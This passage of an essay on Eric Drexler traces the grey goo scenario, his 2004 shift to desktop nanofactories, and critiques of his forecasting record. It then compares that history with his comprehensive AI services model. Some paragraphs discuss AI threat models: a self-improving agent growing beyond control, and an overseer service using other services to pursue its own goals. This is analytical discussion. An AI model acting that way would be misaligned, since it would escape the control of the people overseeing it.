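The arithmetic comes from a chapter on abundance, where Drexler meant it as good news. He imagined a single replicator, a machine that copies itself, floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A copy takes about a billion atoms, and the replicator places a million a second, so it finishes one in a thousand seconds. The copies also copy themselves, so after *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1000) replicators.

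Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which gives about 69 billion replicators. If they are mostly carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so together they weigh little more than a milligram. Reaching a tonne takes 66 doublings, or about 18 hours. After 138 doublings, a little over 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before this. The blog essay *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo* (2025) quotes this qualification, but most retellings leave it out. Doubling stops when the chemicals run out, so a replicator is dangerous only if it can work outside the bottle and copy itself from whatever it finds there.

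Drexler took up that possibility in a later chapter, "Engines of Destruction". Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, he warned, and tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that the danger had become known as the "gray goo problem" among people who followed the subject. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

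Consuming the biosphere would be harder than the passage suggests. The bottle already contains the molecules a replicator needs, while a replicator in a forest would have to find its materials, break them down, sort them and get energy. It would also give off heat, which could reveal it. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators slow enough to avoid obvious warming of the climate would need about twenty months to consume the biosphere, and that faster ones would be easier to detect. That would leave much more time to respond than "a matter of days", though it would still be a catastrophe if nobody could stop them.

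### Joy, Crichton and the newspapers

For fourteen years the warning circulated mainly among people interested in nanotechnology. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave it a much larger audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He recalled that reading *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s had left him feeling calm about the future. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. But in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers.

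Bill Joy reprinted the grey goo passage almost whole and made it more frightening. He now thought some of Drexler's proposed safeguards were naive, and he judged the dangers greater than Drexler had. He wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", and he thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years. He also treated self-replication as the common danger in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because a bomb goes off only once, while a machine that copies itself can multiply out of control. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

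Joy's forecast of an assembler within twenty years rested on a weak inference, because progress on molecules that work as switches is little evidence of progress on machines that build things. No assembler had been built when the twenty years ended in 2020. But Joy was a respected engineer with no stake in Drexler's programme, so readers who would have ignored a nanotechnology enthusiast had reason to listen to him.

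Drexler's association with Joy soon confused people about what he wanted. In September 2002 a news digest from the Association for Computing Machinery, summarising a *Financial Times* article, listed the two men as "opposition figures" who had envisioned doomsday. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, explained that he was in favour of nanotechnology.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* came out two months later. University of Toronto Magazine describes its villains as swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people. They hunt, learn and imitate human beings, unlike Drexler's replicators. In 2003 the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, included grey goo among the possible disasters in a book that gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century. British newspapers then reported that Prince Charles was worried about it too. The prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never used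 the expression and didn't believe in the scenario.

The general public may not have been very frightened. ETC Group, a Canadian organisation campaigning for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, searched the internet for Drexler, Crichton, *Prey*, goo and fear, and its *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) reports that the search produced 60 entries. These came from *Nature*, *The Economist*, the industry's trade press and scientists testifying to legislatures, and none came from *Time*, *Newsweek*, *People* or *USA Today*. *Prey* had spent eight weeks on the *New York Times* paperback list, compared with 106 for the racehorse biography *Seabiscuit*. ETC Group concluded that nanotechnology's own promoters were keeping the grey goo story in circulation by complaining about it.

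The method was crude, because a search that requires Drexler's name favours specialist publications and a paperback chart leaves out hardback sales of the novel. ETC Group also had a motive, since it wanted attention to move from imaginary robots to particles already on sale. Even so, its explanation fits what happened in Washington, where the people known to have worried about self-replicating machines in 2003 were industry lobbyists. Drexler got the blame whether the public was frightened or officials only thought so.

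### Factories without free-living replicators

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" appeared in the journal *Nanotechnology* on 9 June 2004, with Phoenix as first author. It addressed the problem behind Smalley's 2001 calculation, which was how to get enough nanoscale machines to make anything in useful amounts. Drexler's model in 1986 was the living cell, which carries its own instructions and equipment and divides, but he and Phoenix now used a factory as their model instead.

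The device resembled the nanofactory that Drexler had described to Smalley, and it might sit on a desk. Its nanoscale tools would be fixed in place, an outside computer would send the instructions, and people would supply power and purified chemicals. *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (Rincon, 2004, BBC News) explained that Phoenix and Drexler called this "autoproduction" to distinguish it from self-replication.

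Production can still grow exponentially. If each factory took a day to make another, one factory would become about a billion in thirty days. ETC Group's description of factories with no "self-replicating capability" could mislead a reader on this point. Drexler confirmed years later that a nanofactory could manufacture another one, most likely as several pieces that fit together. His remarks appear in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), notes made by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was looking into the subject. But the doubling can continue only as long as people join the pieces, connect the power and keep delivering chemicals.

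This is also why Phoenix and Drexler thought it implausible that a runaway replicator would arise by accident. They thought someone would have to build one deliberately. To survive outdoors, a machine would have to carry a complete set of instructions, move about, process whatever materials it found and keep working in dirt and water. A factory needs none of these abilities, and each would make it more complicated and less efficient. A factory that breaks down makes faulty goods or nothing at all. It also wouldn't evolve the missing abilities, because its design doesn't pass through generations of small, workable mutations as a bacterium's does.

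Phoenix and Drexler held that a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build, though they did not call it impossible. They saw little reason to try and thought governments should prohibit building anything like one. About a week earlier, a study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, with Freitas as a consultant, had concluded that self-replicating machine systems were feasible, so people in Drexler's circle had not dropped the idea.

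The argument from incentives is the least convincing part of the case. People have written destructive computer viruses for very little gain, and Joy most feared individuals who had the knowledge and wished to do harm. The paper's better answer is that such people would have easier options. Phoenix and Drexler wrote that a non-replicating weapon "could be more rapidly destructive and harder to find". Factories could make such weapons in unprecedented quantities, and the two men named an arms race, war, terrorism and oppression as possible results. Open Philanthropy's page on atomically precise manufacturing later put the risks in much the same order, with cheap new weapons first and grey goo as something that people would have to design deliberately.

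### What Drexler withdrew and what he kept

The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, announced the paper under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) and wrote that Drexler "admits" self-replicating machines are not vital for large-scale molecular manufacture. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades", and *The Scotsman* reported that the "destruction theorist" had changed tack.

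Nine days after the paper came out, Drexler (2004) gave his own account in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *The Times Higher Education Supplement*. Asked what he would do differently if he could go back twenty years, he said he would have chosen a "less appealingly alliterative" name and started sooner to describe molecular manufacturing as the work of desktop factories rather than as something like biology. Readers would then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm. He had expected his warning to cause some discomfort, but had not expected swarms to dominate the popular idea of the field. He now called the scenario an "obsolete distraction".

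He presented some of this as a matter of wording, but he had also changed the claim. In *Engines of Creation* in 1986, he had warned about accidents. The less exciting name he later proposed, "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", described a disaster that someone would have to engineer on purpose. Preventing that requires different precautions from preventing an accidental release that might happen at a careless laboratory.

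Drexler kept much of his earlier position. He told Rincon that the scenario was "well within the realm of physical law". He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, and he did not retract any of his claims about molecular manufacturing itself. The chief danger, he wrote, was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a world of economic and strategic competition. He also complained that scientists, in trying to calm fears of goo, had falsely denied that the technology could work.

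The headlines left out these distinctions. ETC Group complained that journalists had "completely missed" the warning about weapons, but Rincon had reported it clearly. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported both that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and that it might produce a far more serious danger than goo. Drexler quoted this as an example of incoherent coverage, though the journal paper had argued something close to both, that the factories themselves were safe but what people made with them might not be.

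### Correction or retreat under pressure

In its announcement, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), the Foresight Institute presented the paper as a scientist's effort to calm the public. It described the fear of grey goo as "overactive" and said the paper addressed it scientifically. By this account, Drexler acted as people hope scientists will, re-examining his own alarming claim, finding a better design and publishing the result in a journal.

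The less flattering account is that Drexler withdrew his warning once it had begun to hurt him. Critics mostly left readers to infer this. Rincon wrote that he had "backed away from his famous claim", and the Institute of Physics used a verb that suggests a confession. ETC Group wrote that the article "reverses his earlier position", and found it unclear whether Phoenix and Drexler meant to raise concern, reduce it or both. None of them directly accused Drexler of acting out of self-interest.

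The timing gives the suspicion some support. Smalley had accused Drexler of scaring children only six months earlier, just after Congress dropped the feasibility study Drexler wanted. Drexler openly acknowledged that grey goo had become a burden, writing that the resulting polarisation had hindered research.

The history of Drexler's designs counts against the view that he retreated only to seem harmless. He wrote in 2004 that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. *Nanosystems* supports this, because it described factory-like machinery in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay and before any federal nanotechnology programme existed that could exclude his work. His 2003 reply to Smalley had also left out replicating nanobots. And someone with that aim would hardly have warned of mass-produced weapons in place of accidental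 goo.

The most likely explanation, which draws on both sides, is that Drexler changed the design early for engineering reasons and publicised the change late, when the old picture was doing him obvious damage. The delay hurt him, because for about twelve years the version of his idea that most people knew was one he had largely stopped using, and he let others describe it for him. If the paper was meant to win over his scientific critics, there was little sign that it had. ETC Group noted that none had yet responded in public, and it could not tell whether they would find nanofactories any more plausible than nanobots.

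### The same form of argument in his work on AI

Fifteen years later Drexler published a report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), his model of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task. In it he opposed a widely held view of the danger, that a single AI agent, a system that plans and acts in pursuit of goals, would improve itself repeatedly until nobody could control it. Two early readers noticed that he had made a similar argument before.

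Peter McCluskey's review, *Drexler on AI Risk*, compares Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model to his work on nanotechnology in a section headed "A Nanotech Analogy". According to McCluskey, worries about grey goo led Drexler to recommend a safer strategy, in which no single machine could copy itself but factories could be used to improve factories. McCluskey wrote that CAIS "removes the 'self-' from recursive self-improvement", as nanofactories had removed it from self-replication. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, drew the same comparison in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He saw "clear parallels" between Drexler's preference for atomically precise manufacturing over self-replicating nanomachines and his preference for services over a self-improving superintelligence.

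In a further resemblance that neither of them spelled out, both of Drexler's designs keep the runaway growth but without a runaway machine. Nanofactories can make more nanofactories. EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) is the transcript of a talk he gave in London to effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. In it he described AI services that include "the service of developing new services". He said that such a technology base is not inherently an agent. People remain part of the process in both designs, at least at first, and the main danger becomes how they decide to use the technology.

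Drexler also thinks that in both cases people mistakenly expect machines to behave like organisms, because organisms are the only examples they have. In 2004 he regretted having introduced nanomachines through a biological picture. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) opens with the observation that every intelligence we have known arose through evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about what intelligence must be.

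The two arguments are similar in form but not equally strong. McCluskey thought it fairly clear that most nanotechnology developers would prefer factories, which were safer and had few drawbacks. He was less sure about the incentives in AI, because a unified agent might be better at some tasks. Ngo argued that it probably would be, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts and companies will be under pressure to remove slow human decision-makers from the process. A replicator that has to forage in the wild would be worse at manufacturing than a factory, but companies may well get more work from an AI that pursues a goal without waiting for people.

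The safe and dangerous versions may also be closer together in AI than in nanotechnology. Turning a desktop factory into a free-living replicator would mean inventing systems for feeding, moving and surviving that the factory doesn't need. An AI agent might need only some software to coordinate services that already exist. McCluskey presumed, though he framed it as a question, that publicly available services would not be general enough for just anyone to assemble them into an agent. The overseer that worried Ngo has no counterpart in a nanofactory. It would be a service trained to combine the others, and it could use them to pursue its own goals.

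Neither Ngo nor McCluskey held Drexler's change of mind about replicators against him. Ngo called it "useful" context and gave it two sentences before turning to the model. McCluskey thought Drexler's background had probably influenced his views on AI, but suspected that equally irrelevant influences lay behind his opponents' views, and added that this "doesn't suggest much about who's right". Neither named the 2004 paper, mentioned the headlines or the expressions of regret, or credited Drexler with correcting himself. *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo* compares the old excitement about replicators with current talk about AI. It mentions that Drexler later saw no good reason to build a replicator, but not that he went on to write about AI.

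## The view that the disputes made his AI work seem marginal

By the time Drexler published his main report on AI, a Nobel laureate had accused him of scaring children, Congress had dropped the study he wanted, and newspapers had reported that he no longer believed his most famous warning. One view is that this history denied his AI work a fair hearing. The case for this view rests on three claims: he had lost his standing as a scientist, readers connected him with a subject that serious people avoided, and his forecasts had failed so badly that nobody should trust the next ones. These claims come from different people, including both critics and strong supporters of Drexler.

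### Standing among scientists

Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on nanoscale materials, has argued against Drexler's machines for two decades, so he has little reason to exaggerate how badly other scientists treated Drexler. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a book review on his blog Soft Machines, Jones writes that the US scientific establishment marginalised and even derided Drexler as the federal nanotechnology programme got under way. He thinks this was unfair. He disagrees with Drexler on many scientific points, but credits him with seeing early that living cells prove complex nanoscale machines are possible, and calls him "interestingly wrong".

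The disputes could have hurt the reception of Drexler's AI work. Few people will check a long report on the future of AI line by line, so researchers look first at who wrote it. Drexler had not built his reputation in machine learning, and most of the scientists who could have vouched for his earlier work had declined to. His post at Oxford may not have helped much with engineers. In his 2018 talk, which EA Global transcribed, he joked that his business card said "philosophy" and that this had surprised him.

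The same talk contains evidence against the idea. Drexler told the audience that he had given similar talks at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies, and he repeated a comment that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made at one of them. These talks don't show that the companies agreed with him, and he naturally did not list any places that had turned him down. But chemists' low opinion of him had not kept him out of the companies whose plans he most wanted to influence. Jones suggests a possible reason. He calls complaints about Drexler's treatment parochial and writes that this bit of American academic politics just doesn't matter in Europe, Korea, Japan or China. Drexler did his AI work in England, at an institute with no stake in how the US government defined nanotechnology.

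Another explanation for any lack of attention is that Drexler came late to the debate. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, discussed AI safety with him around 1990 and told him to write his ideas up. Drexler said in 2018 that he had only just done so, after "decades of procrastination". By then other writers had set the terms of the debate, above all Nick Bostrom, who worked across the hall from him and whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014. Drexler rejected those terms, and doing so as a latecomer would have made it hard to get attention whatever chemists thought of him.

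### A subject people stopped discussing

Drexler came closest to describing the problem himself near the start of that talk. He said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that now "you can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology." He put this down to the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise in public without seeming extreme.

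Drexler made the remark in passing and did not say that anyone had held nanotechnology against his work on AI. Taken literally, it was good news for that work, since the window had moved towards AI. The change could hurt him only if people's low opinion of nanotechnology extended to him.

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, who try to reason more clearly and often write about AI, one commenter described something similar, calling nanotechnology "incredibly low status" and complaining that people who should know better treat believing it is physically possible as a sign of craziness. If they do, Drexler is the person most likely to suffer for it. The commenter added that the same intuitions had led the same people to dismiss advanced AI five years earlier. But the commenter also partly welcomed the stigma, believing that without it Sam Altman, the head of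 OpenAI, would probably try to build the technology.

This is weak evidence. The commenter, who believed in nanotechnology, was describing opponents, gave no examples, and wrote nothing about Drexler's work on AI. Another participant in the discussion suspected that the early nanotechnology community had partly defeated itself by presenting its own idea as an extinction risk from the start. Fear of grey goo, this person thought, must have inhibited its members in seeking support, whereas by 2025 an extinction risk had become a normal part of doing business. The participant admitted that this was a guess. But AI companies have raised enormous sums while warning that their product might be catastrophic, so alarming people cannot have been enough by itself to make a subject disreputable.

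Cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, offers a clearer case of harm by association. In the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun Disappointment in the Future*, a supporter of brain preservation urged the cryonics movement to "quietly drop the Drexler nonsense", which the commenter said had damaged its reputation over the past generation. The commenter wanted the movement to concentrate on preserving brains better with existing tools and stop speculating about how to revive them. But cryonics had relied on Drexler's hypothetical machines to repair frozen tissue, whereas his model of AI services needs no assemblers. A reader can accept all of that model while thinking molecular manufacturing absurd.

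Drexler now avoids the word "nanotechnology" when he introduces himself to readers of his AI writing. In *About the Author*, the biography on his AI Prospects site, he describes himself as a senior research fellow at RAND Europe who studies the geopolitical implications of advanced AI. He still mentions his earlier work, including his 1981 paper, the book *Nanosystems*, and a roadmap for "productive nanosystems" that he led for the Battelle Memorial Institute with support from several US national laboratories, but he calls it all "molecular systems engineering". He does not mention the Foresight Institute or his quarrel with Smalley.

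His motive is unknown. He may want to avoid a stigma, or he may think the old word would mislead people now that most scientists use it for something else. He had already moved to "atomically precise manufacturing" by 2013, six years before his report on AI services, so he did not start avoiding the old name for the sake of AI readers. His biography also makes it hard to call him marginal without qualification, since he advises the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment in addition to his post at RAND. These are policy and safety organisations, though, so his posts there are weak evidence of his standing with the engineers who build AI systems.

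### The forecasts of 1986 and 1995

Readers who don't care about Smalley, Congress or status can still hold missed forecasts against Drexler. The older of the two main examples comes from *Engines of Creation*. Peter McCluskey, who had compared AI services with nanofactories in his review of the 2019 report, discussed the book in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (Bayesian Investor, 2022). According to him, Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist in thirty years, or by 2016.

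Some of the book's other forecasts were more cautious, and not all of their dates have passed. Drexler wrote that the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 seemed likely to keep a thirty-year-old alive into the 2040s and 2050s, when rejuvenation might be possible. He said people under thirty could look forward to this "at least tentatively". A disappointed reader, about to turn 54, later complained on LessWrong that nobody of that generation had seen medicine overtake ageing. But someone who was thirty in 1986 turned seventy in 2026, so it is too early to call this forecast wrong, though it looks unlikely.

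McCluskey blames institutions for the failure of the assembler forecast. He argues that Drexler assumed at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. McCluskey now thinks the United States could do so only from about 1940 to 1969, when fear of a powerful enemy kept ordinary politics out of large projects. Private money could not replace government funding, because the research might take ten or twenty years and its profits would be hard to capture. The first assemblers would help competitors make better ones, much as early work on operating systems gave IBM and Bell Labs little advantage over Microsoft and Apple. He also thinks universities were not interested in the goal.

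If McCluskey is right, the forecast failed partly because nobody paid for the research, and Drexler's exclusion from the federal programme helped to ruin his record as well as his reputation. Jones doubts this. He reports a claim by J. Storrs Hall that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough, and replies that in that case somebody in Europe or the Far East would have done it. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because governments often copy one another's research priorities, and perhaps none wanted to fund a theorist whom American chemists had rejected. Jones's other point is harder to answer. Years ago he published a list of six scientific and technical obstacles to Drexler's machines, and he sees little progress on any of them. He says Drexler's version of nanotechnology has made "close to zero progress" over the past twenty years.

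The more damaging forecasts appeared in 1995 in *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Reboil's *Extropy* lists an article called "Future Forecasts" in issue 15, with seven contributors: Drexler, the magazine's editor Max More, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, the futurist FM-2030, Mark Miller of the hypertext project Xanadu, and Nick Szabo, who wrote on smart contracts in the following issue.

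In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) announced a retrospective on these forecasts and explained that the seven had given their best estimates of when various things would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters". A best estimate should be too early about half the time, so one late arrival would say little about a forecaster's judgment. But Drexler was too early on nearly everything that people later quoted against him.

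### The dispute under Cotton-Barratt's essay

The fullest argument about this record took place on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, in the comments on an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The essay recommended Drexler's writing on AI and advised people how to read it. A commenter objected that Drexler's earlier predictions seemed "to have gone very poorly", citing an evaluation of forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995. The date and number of forecasters match those in Tabarrok's retrospective.

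Drexler had come last of the seven. According to the commenter, he had predicted that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds (human minds running on computers) and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. The commenter asked why, given this record, anyone should be interested in what he predicts now. The commenter did not mean this as a personal attack and credited Drexler with inspiring scientists.

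Three of these forecasts are wrong, or at least far too early. The last was physically impossible in that time if Drexler meant an economy at other stars. A ship that left Earth in 1995 would have had to average nearly 14 per cent of the speed of light to reach even the nearest star by 2026, and there would then have been no time to build an economy there. The commenter may have meant an economy off the Earth, which would fit better with questions about asteroids.

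One reader replied by citing a forecast of Drexler's that had come true. In 1986 Drexler had written that a global hypertext system, a network of linked documents, would be available within a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined such a thing. The Web opened to the public in 1991 and had millions of users by 1996. It was a good forecast, though it helped that Drexler knew of the Xanadu project's plans for such a system. He also expected links that worked in both directions, so that anyone reading a claim could find the published criticisms of it, but the Web had no such links. His defenders usually say that he is right about designs and wrong about dates, which doesn't fit this case.

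The same reader added that Drexler had almost entirely stopped giving dates, and that people should read him to imagine which technologies are possible. Cotton-Barratt similarly thought Drexler was strong on the shape of possible technologies, but had never considered him especially good at timelines. He noted that thirty years had passed and that Drexler was in some ways a different person. He thought it quite plausible that everything on the 1995 list would happen in the next thirty years, and argued that Drexler would then have been wrong by a factor of two, which would be "mostly a win". The commenter promised to eat a hat if more than one of the items happened in that time.

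The factor-of-two defence is too generous. A thirty-year forecast that comes true after sixty years shows that its author understood what was possible, but it would have ruined anyone who planned around it. The defence also counts successes that have not happened yet. Distinguishing possibility from timing is a better defence, because judging whether something is possible takes physics and engineering, while predicting when it will exist also requires guessing who will want it, who will pay and what will go wrong. Forecasters may also favour dates that suit them. A commenter on another LessWrong discussion, *Futurism's Track Record*, told transhumanists to stop setting dates for immortality that fall within their own life expectancy. Someone with that bias might be a poor judge of when ageing will end but a good judge of how to organise AI systems.

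The commenter did not accept the distinction, replying that Drexler had argued very persuasively for a picture of the future that "turned out to be badly wrong", and that he did not seem to have lost any authority among effective altruists as a result. The commenter added that hundreds of people were discussing AI, many with more expertise and no record of such errors, yet Cotton-Barratt had not written a similar essay about any of them.

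Cotton-Barratt ended the exchange, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, by defending his essay as a way to point people to a perspective they might themselves judge useful. He had found Drexler's writing on AI "singularly helpful" in forming his own views. He welcomed the counterargument but said it had not persuaded him. He had already written that he was not asking anyone to defer to Drexler, and that readers could find out for themselves whether the work was worth their time.

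The commenter was complaining that Drexler still had authority among effective altruists when his record should have ended it. That is nearly the opposite of saying that Drexler's past has hurt his AI work, though people who say so often have this sort of exchange in mind. The commenter also didn't mention Smalley, the federal programme or grey goo. Anyone who scored the 1995 forecasts would have found the same misses if none of those disputes had taken place.

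### How much a missed date should count

A long list of misses is normal for famous futurists. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu puts the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts at 7 per cent and that of the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent. That only partly excuses Drexler, because he also finished behind six people who answered the same questions and mostly shared his hopes. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned a study of forecasts by three science fiction writers, uses a gentler test. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he writes that he cares more about whether predictions were non-obvious and sometimes correct than about whether the forecasters knew how uncertain they were. Drexler passes that test with hypertext alone, though anyone who makes enough bold forecasts will eventually pass it.

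The misses on the 1995 list are also closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Drexler expected assemblers to make the machines that would repair frozen bodies, to provide the tools for reading a brain in enough detail to copy it, and to make space industry cheap. Once assemblers failed to appear, the other forecasts were almost bound to fail too.

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far a mistake about dates should lower a reader's trust in a claim about how AI systems will be designed. Suppose a reader thinks Drexler is equally likely to be a sound or a poor judge of design. Suppose also that sound judges' design claims prove right 60 per cent of the time and poor judges' claims 20 per cent. Before looking at his record, the reader should give one of his design claims a 40 per cent chance of being right.

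The reader then learns about the missed dates. If long-range dates are hard for everybody to predict, even a sound judge of design might miss them badly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a poor judge. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Drexler is a sound judge falls from 50 per cent to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 44 per cent. The chance that his design claim is right falls from 40 to 37.5 per cent, which hardly matters.

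The commenter evidently thinks the two skills are more closely linked. Suppose that a sound judge of design would miss the dates that badly only 30 per cent of the time. The chance that Drexler is a sound judge then drops to 25 per cent, and the chance that his claim is right to 30 per cent. This substantial loss of trust is a reason to read him sceptically, but not to ignore him.

Now suppose the reader examines Drexler's argument itself. If 90 per cent of correct arguments and 30 per cent of mistaken ones convince this reader, being convinced triples the odds that Drexler's claim is right. If Drexler is so persuasive that 75 per cent of his mistaken arguments would also convince the reader, being convinced multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

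| What the reader assumes about the missed dates | Before reading the argument | Convinced, and good at spotting his mistakes | Convinced, but poor at spotting his mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are ignored | 40% | 67% | 44% |
| They are weakly linked to design skill | 37.5% | 64% | 42% |
| They are strongly linked to design skill | 30% | 56% | 34% |

In this example, the missed dates lower the claim's probability by at most about eleven percentage points, while the reader's ability to tell Drexler's good arguments from his bad ones changes it by more than twenty. Cotton-Barratt's advice to judge the arguments for oneself is therefore sound for readers who can do so, but it gives others little protection. For the same reason, the commenter's remark about persuasive arguments that turned out wrong is a much stronger objection than the list of failed dates.

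Whether the remark is true depends on what counts as wrong. Nobody has built an assembler or shown that one is impossible, so Drexler's technical case in *Nanosystems* is neither proven nor refuted. He was much more clearly wrong about how the world would respond to it. McCluskey's explanation, offered partly in Drexler's defence, is that Drexler misjudged what governments and companies would do. The services model, taken as a forecast, also assumes something about incentives: that developers will mostly find it in their interest to build services that do bounded tasks instead of a single powerful agent. McCluskey and Richard Ngo both had doubts about this. A reader who wants to learn from the nanotechnology forecasts should therefore be most careful with what Drexler writes about incentives and less worried about whether the systems he describes could work. The forecasts in the 2019 report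 are better evidence still, because they concern AI directly.

### Critics of the wider movement

Jones made his remarks about Drexler in a review of *More Everything Forever*, a 2025 book by Adam Becker, a science writer trained as an astrophysicist. Becker attacks what he calls "the ideology of technological salvation", which he finds among Silicon Valley's billionaires and the thinkers they admire. As Jones summarises it, believers reduce every human problem to a technological one, expect the solutions to be immensely profitable, and hope to use technology to escape ageing and death.

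Jones recognised these people. In 2005 he met Drexler at a Foresight Institute meeting in San Francisco, where he had gone to argue that nanotechnology should be more like biology and less like mechanical engineering. Everyone was cordial, but he felt uncomfortable among "a large congregation whose belief system I didn't share". Most attendees expected Drexler's machines to bring material abundance and end disease, and thought that people would merge with intelligent machines or be surpassed by them. The crowd included dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the military-industrial complex and the occasional congressman. Twenty years later, Jones writes, the same outlook has reached a vice-president and people with hundreds of billions of dollars.

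This is about the strongest case for guilt by association. A reader persuaded by Becker and Jones might dismiss Drexler's AI work, along with mind uploading and Mars colonies, without reading it. But Jones's review presents Drexler as the originator of the nanotechnology on which these hopes depend and as a former associate of Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space colonies. It does not discuss Drexler's writing on AI, and nothing in its account of Becker's book suggests that Becker does. Becker is interested in a different kind of AI philosopher. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that the book begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a glorious future if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong. Farrell compares such hopes to those of the alchemists who lived off Renaissance kings.

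Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky about much of this. One EA Forum reader objected to treating the two as the same, pointing out that Drexler spends much of his report rebutting the arguments that Yudkowsky and Bostrom give for expecting an AI takeover. Drexler also shares some ground with his critics. Jones praises Becker for noticing how slippery the term "artificial general intelligence" has become. Jones recalls that ten years ago people who used it assumed a machine with its own agency and some form of consciousness, while companies now often mean one that can do any economically useful work. Drexler had told his London audience in 2018 that the two meanings needed to be separated. He used the name "comprehensive AI services" because people who heard "AGI" assumed an agent, and he thought AI could become able to do nearly everything without being one.

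Jones could have used that argument, and he had known of Drexler for at least twenty years. His essay, which has "superintelligence" in its title, recalled Drexler's nanotechnology fairly and in detail but left out Drexler's own report on superintelligence. Jones may not have known of the report, or he may have thought it didn't belong in a review of someone else's book. Either way, at least one well-informed scientist still wrote about Drexler only in connection with nanotechnology.

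## The view that the disputes left him the authority of a foresight figure

The commenter who complained that failed forecasts had not reduced Drexler's authority among effective altruists assumed he had some. His admirers agree, and they think he earned it. By 2019 he had spent about forty years on technologies that did not exist yet and the harm they might do. On this view, people in the network of rationalists and effective altruists around LessWrong and the EA Forum read his long report on AI more patiently than they would have read the same report from a newcomer. If so, the nanotechnology years helped his AI work, even though they ended in defeat.

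### Forty years on dangerous technologies

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that AI and nanotechnology would advance each other. He expected limited AI programs to help engineers design smaller chips, which would run better programs. Those programs would help with protein folding and genetic engineering until someone could build a crude first assembler. Assemblers would then make computers so small and cheap that general AI would follow. The early steps look right in 2026, when AI helps to design both chips and proteins. But he had the order of the later steps wrong, because AI has become very general before anyone has built an assembler.

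In 2021 a writer on LessWrong traced a century of thinking about human extinction and credited the book with a method that later writers on the subject took for granted. The method was to put the expected breakthroughs in order and ask which danger would arrive first. The same writer later judged that, of everyone in that history, Drexler had made "the most unique contribution with the least antecedent or precedent". The writer was replying to someone who knew of nobody who could have taken Drexler's place and created even 95 per cent of the same ideas and institutions.

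Drexler dated his research to 1977 and told a historian that he found Feynman's 1959 talk only while looking up references for his 1981 paper. If so, he made himself look less original than he was by presenting his work as a continuation of Feynman's.

All this praise is for Drexler's work on nanotechnology and the institutions he built around it. Original ideas can also be wrong, as his predicted dates for assemblers were. A better reason to listen to him on AI is that he has worked on the politics of dangerous technologies for as long as on the technologies themselves. In 1986 he feared a race between the superpowers to build assemblers, and considered whether Americans and Soviets might develop defences together. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that countries should develop atomically precise manufacturing cooperatively and in the open. He worried that a debate centred on arms control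 would lead governments to plan for resource conflicts that the technology could make obsolete.

His writing on AI makes nearly the same case as his writing on nanotechnology, that arms races are a bad choice for every side because advanced AI could leave everyone much better off. No government has tried this approach in either field, so his persistence is not evidence that it would work. But he has spent thirty years hearing the objections, which a newcomer to AI strategy would not have done.

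### Posts and invitations

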